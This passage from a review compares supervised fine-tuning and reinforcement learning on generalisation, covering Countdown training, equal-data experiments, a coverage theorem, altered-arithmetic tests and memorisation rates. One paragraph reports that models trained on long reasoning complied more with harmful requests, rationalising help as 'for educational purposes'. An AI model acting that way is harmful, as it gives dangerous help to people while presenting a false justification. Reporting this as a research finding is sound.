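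In the number game, Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in the card game. Training on it nearly tripled the AIME score, although it contains no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Learning them seems to require a capable base model. Training on Countdown raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, only from 1.7 to 2.3. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the long mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model copied the length of the solutions and barely improved or got worse.

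Models trained to produce long reasoning complied more often with harmful requests. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 67% of responses to such requests showed signs of justifying help, for example as being "for educational purposes", compared with 6% before training. The figure was 31% after training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* tests transfer between subjects, not a changed rule, so it doesn't show that longer training would have fixed the failure on the card game. But when Lin and colleagues trained on answers alone, success under new rules usually rose briefly and then collapsed as training continued. Longer training probably helps when the data contain a procedure worth learning, and strengthens the shortcut when they contain only answers under one rule. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning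 Large Language Models* (2026), similarly suggests that poor generalisation may come from bad training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

### As much data as reinforcement learning gets

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning and supervised training different amounts of data. In their setup, reinforcement learning generated eight attempts at each problem, while supervised training usually gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and language. The solutions for supervised training came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already gone through reinforcement learning, or from both. The model averaged 33.8 before this training, and reinforcement learning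 raised the average to 43.8.

| Source of the supervised solutions | One solution per problem | As many attempts as in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The larger sets contained about 138,000 attempts, of which roughly 99,000 had wrong answers. Including the wrong attempts helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound. Training several times on a smaller set, using a similar amount of computation, worked less well.

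Supervised training roughly matched reinforcement learning in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but only when at least half of the supervised data came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. They conclude that supervised training can generalise better, but its lead of 0.6 points is no larger than the standard error, which covers only the choice of test questions and not variation between training runs. On Qwen3-8B, the best mixture, with half of the data from each source, led by 0.1 points. Supervised training could pass on what the improved model had learned, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have reached the same performance without reinforcement learning.

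Answer format also seems to explain some of the original gap. The model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10, so the grader probably couldn't parse most of the model's answers. Without MMLU-Pro and a close variant of it, reinforcement learning's lead over this model shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0. Reinforcement learning's lead over the best one-solution mixture, which takes 70% of its data from the reinforcement-learning model, shrinks from 3.7 points to about 0.3.

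### The coverage theorem

Hou and colleagues think that more data helped by covering more ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in the training solutions, such as factoring or modular arithmetic, and found 138 methods, most of them rare. A model trained on solutions that used only the common methods gave 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers using a rare method, compared with 108 for a model trained on ordinary data.

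They also prove a theorem about a simplified model. In plain words, supervised training generalises to the solution methods that its data cover well enough, while reinforcement learning generalises to all of them. Suppose that a question has K valid methods, and that a share p of its training solutions use a particular one. The test question can be solved only by that method. For supervised training and large K, the theorem gives

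```
p ≥ 1 / log K   →   chance of a wrong answer is at most a constant times 1/K³
p ≤ 1 / K       →   chance of a right answer is at most 1/2
```

Taken literally for K = 1,000, the first condition requires a method to appear in at least 14.5% of the solutions, and the second applies to methods that appear in fewer than 0.1%. The theorem does not cover shares between these two values. "Well enough" is a demanding standard, because the shares add up to 100% and so at most six of the 1,000 methods could meet the first condition.

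The theorem also matches the experiments only loosely. It depends on a method's share of the data, but drawing more solutions from the same source mainly adds examples of each method. It doesn't raise a rare method's expected share, although a small sample may miss that method completely.

The proof needs strong simplifying assumptions:

- The model has a single attention layer and takes one training step.
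- Its output layer already connects each clue in a question to the right answer, so it only has to learn which clues to attend to.
- The vectors that represent different clues and words don't overlap at all.
- Each question has one common method in the supervised data, and the others are rare.
- Reinforcement learning uses the exact expected reward, so it can't miss a rare method through bad luck in sampling.

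The last assumption removes one of the main practical difficulties of reinforcement learning, which can improve only on successes the model happens to find. The theorem also covers only unfamiliar problems under unchanged rules, not rule changes such as counting a king as 13.

### Altered arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) reports results less favourable to supervised training. MatheMagic takes simple calculations from GSM8K and changes the arithmetic in one of nine ways. Under ordinary rules, 123 + 10 is 133. If the rule is to negate the result, the answer is −133. If the rule is to reverse the digits of every number, the sum becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and reversing that gives 223. The ordinary answer is still right for about 20% of the questions, so a model that never adapts scores about 20%.

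O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that each contained eight solved examples of a rule. Training on all nine rules raised accuracy on the training items by up to 61 points. The gains were usually much smaller on new items under the same rules, and accuracy on new items fell by 21 points for the rule that swaps two digits.

They also trained models on eight rules and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy on the withheld rule often fell or hardly changed. For example, it fell by 25.5 points for swapped digits and rose by 0.4 points for modular arithmetic. The clear exception was negating the result, where accuracy rose by 31.3 points. Models trained on a single rule got worse on the others.

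MatheMagic's training prompts didn't state the rule, so the model had to work it out from the examples. This difference from the card game may explain why the result seems to contradict the success of varied rules there. Before any fine-tuning, the same model scored 63.5 when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, but only 38.7 with 512 examples and no stated rule. The fine-tuning experiment therefore mostly tests whether a model can learn to discover rules, while instruction tuning is meant to teach it to follow stated ones.

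The new rules also differed more from the training rules. Counting a king as 5 after training on 8 and 9 changes one value, whereas reversing digits and negating a result are different operations. All the training data came from one random seed, which in MatheMagic also sets details such as the constant to add. If those details varied too little, the model may have learned them as fixed facts, much as Llama learned that a king is worth 10.

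### Copying text and keeping to a rule

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a lower score under a new rule doesn't measure such copying. A model can apply the old rule in formulas that weren't in its training data, and it can reproduce its training text while following a new rule.

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, measured copying directly by giving a fine-tuned model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example. They counted the example as memorised if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. They trained on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. Most of their datasets contain a single task, such as summarising news, so these runs are closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to FLAN, but two of the sources, Alpaca and a later FLAN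 collection, mix many kinds of instruction.

| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Mixed instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.7% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 17.7% | 22.5% | 25.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.8% | 26.5% | 29.7% | 25.7% |

Much of the copying began in the first few training passes, often before the model reached its best score on held-out validation examples. A model can therefore memorise its training text while improving on new examples, and choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score doesn't prevent memorisation. Stopping training when partial overlap with the training text passed a set level reduced memorisation in Pythia 2.8B from 12.2% to 5.5%, but lowered task performance by about 7 points. Adding a penalty to the loss for overconfident word sequences reduced memorisation to 3.7% and lowered task performance by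 about 5 points.

Larger models copied more, but in the tests by Farajidizaji and Raina the largest model was generally much better at following an instruction to give the opposite answer. The two results come from different models with different training, but the contrast shows why a copying rate is a poor measure of how much a model depends on a fixed rule. The copying rate matters more directly for privacy and copyright.

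### From puzzles to ordinary datasets

Instruction tuning on many datasets avoids the most obvious cause of the card-game failure, because the instruction changes from task to task. Without using the instruction, a model could not determine whether to translate a sentence or classify it. Within one dataset, however, the labelling rule normally stays the same. HatEval19 applies one definition of "targeted" to all its tweets, and HASOC19 applies another to all its posts. Edman and colleagues left these definitions out of their prompts, so their model could learn them only from the labels. Adding the definitions might not be enough, since each would appear in the same form throughout its dataset, as the value of a king did in the card game.

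Changing the rule is easy in a puzzle, because a program can recalculate the answers. For hate speech, people would have to relabel the same texts under a second definition. Written reasoning may also help less with hate speech, because a model can work out that a king worth 13 requires a new formula, but it can't deduce an annotation convention that isn't in the prompt. Reinforcement learning wouldn't remove this difficulty, because its reward would normally come from the same labels.

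Theory gives some reason to expect similar problems in classification. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a very simple classifier in which several words can express the same label, as "yes" and "true" might. Even if every training answer is correct, learning the wording that one task prefers can shift the boundary between labels and undo correct predictions on earlier tasks. In the idealised setting, reinforcement learning avoids this because it rewards every correct wording equally. The analysis assumes that all tasks share one rule for what the labels mean, so it explains forgetting but not a failure to adopt a new definition.

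The mathematics results apply only partly to instruction tuning. They show that supervised training can improve performance on subjects it didn't include, but that training used long, checked solutions, while many instruction-tuning datasets contain one-word answers. The closest evidence from ordinary data is Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment, but it used released models whose training included more than instruction tuning.

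A more direct test would be to tune a model on many datasets with their definitions included, then swap the definitions of two datasets, such as HatEval19 and HASOC19, and check whether the model's labels change to match.
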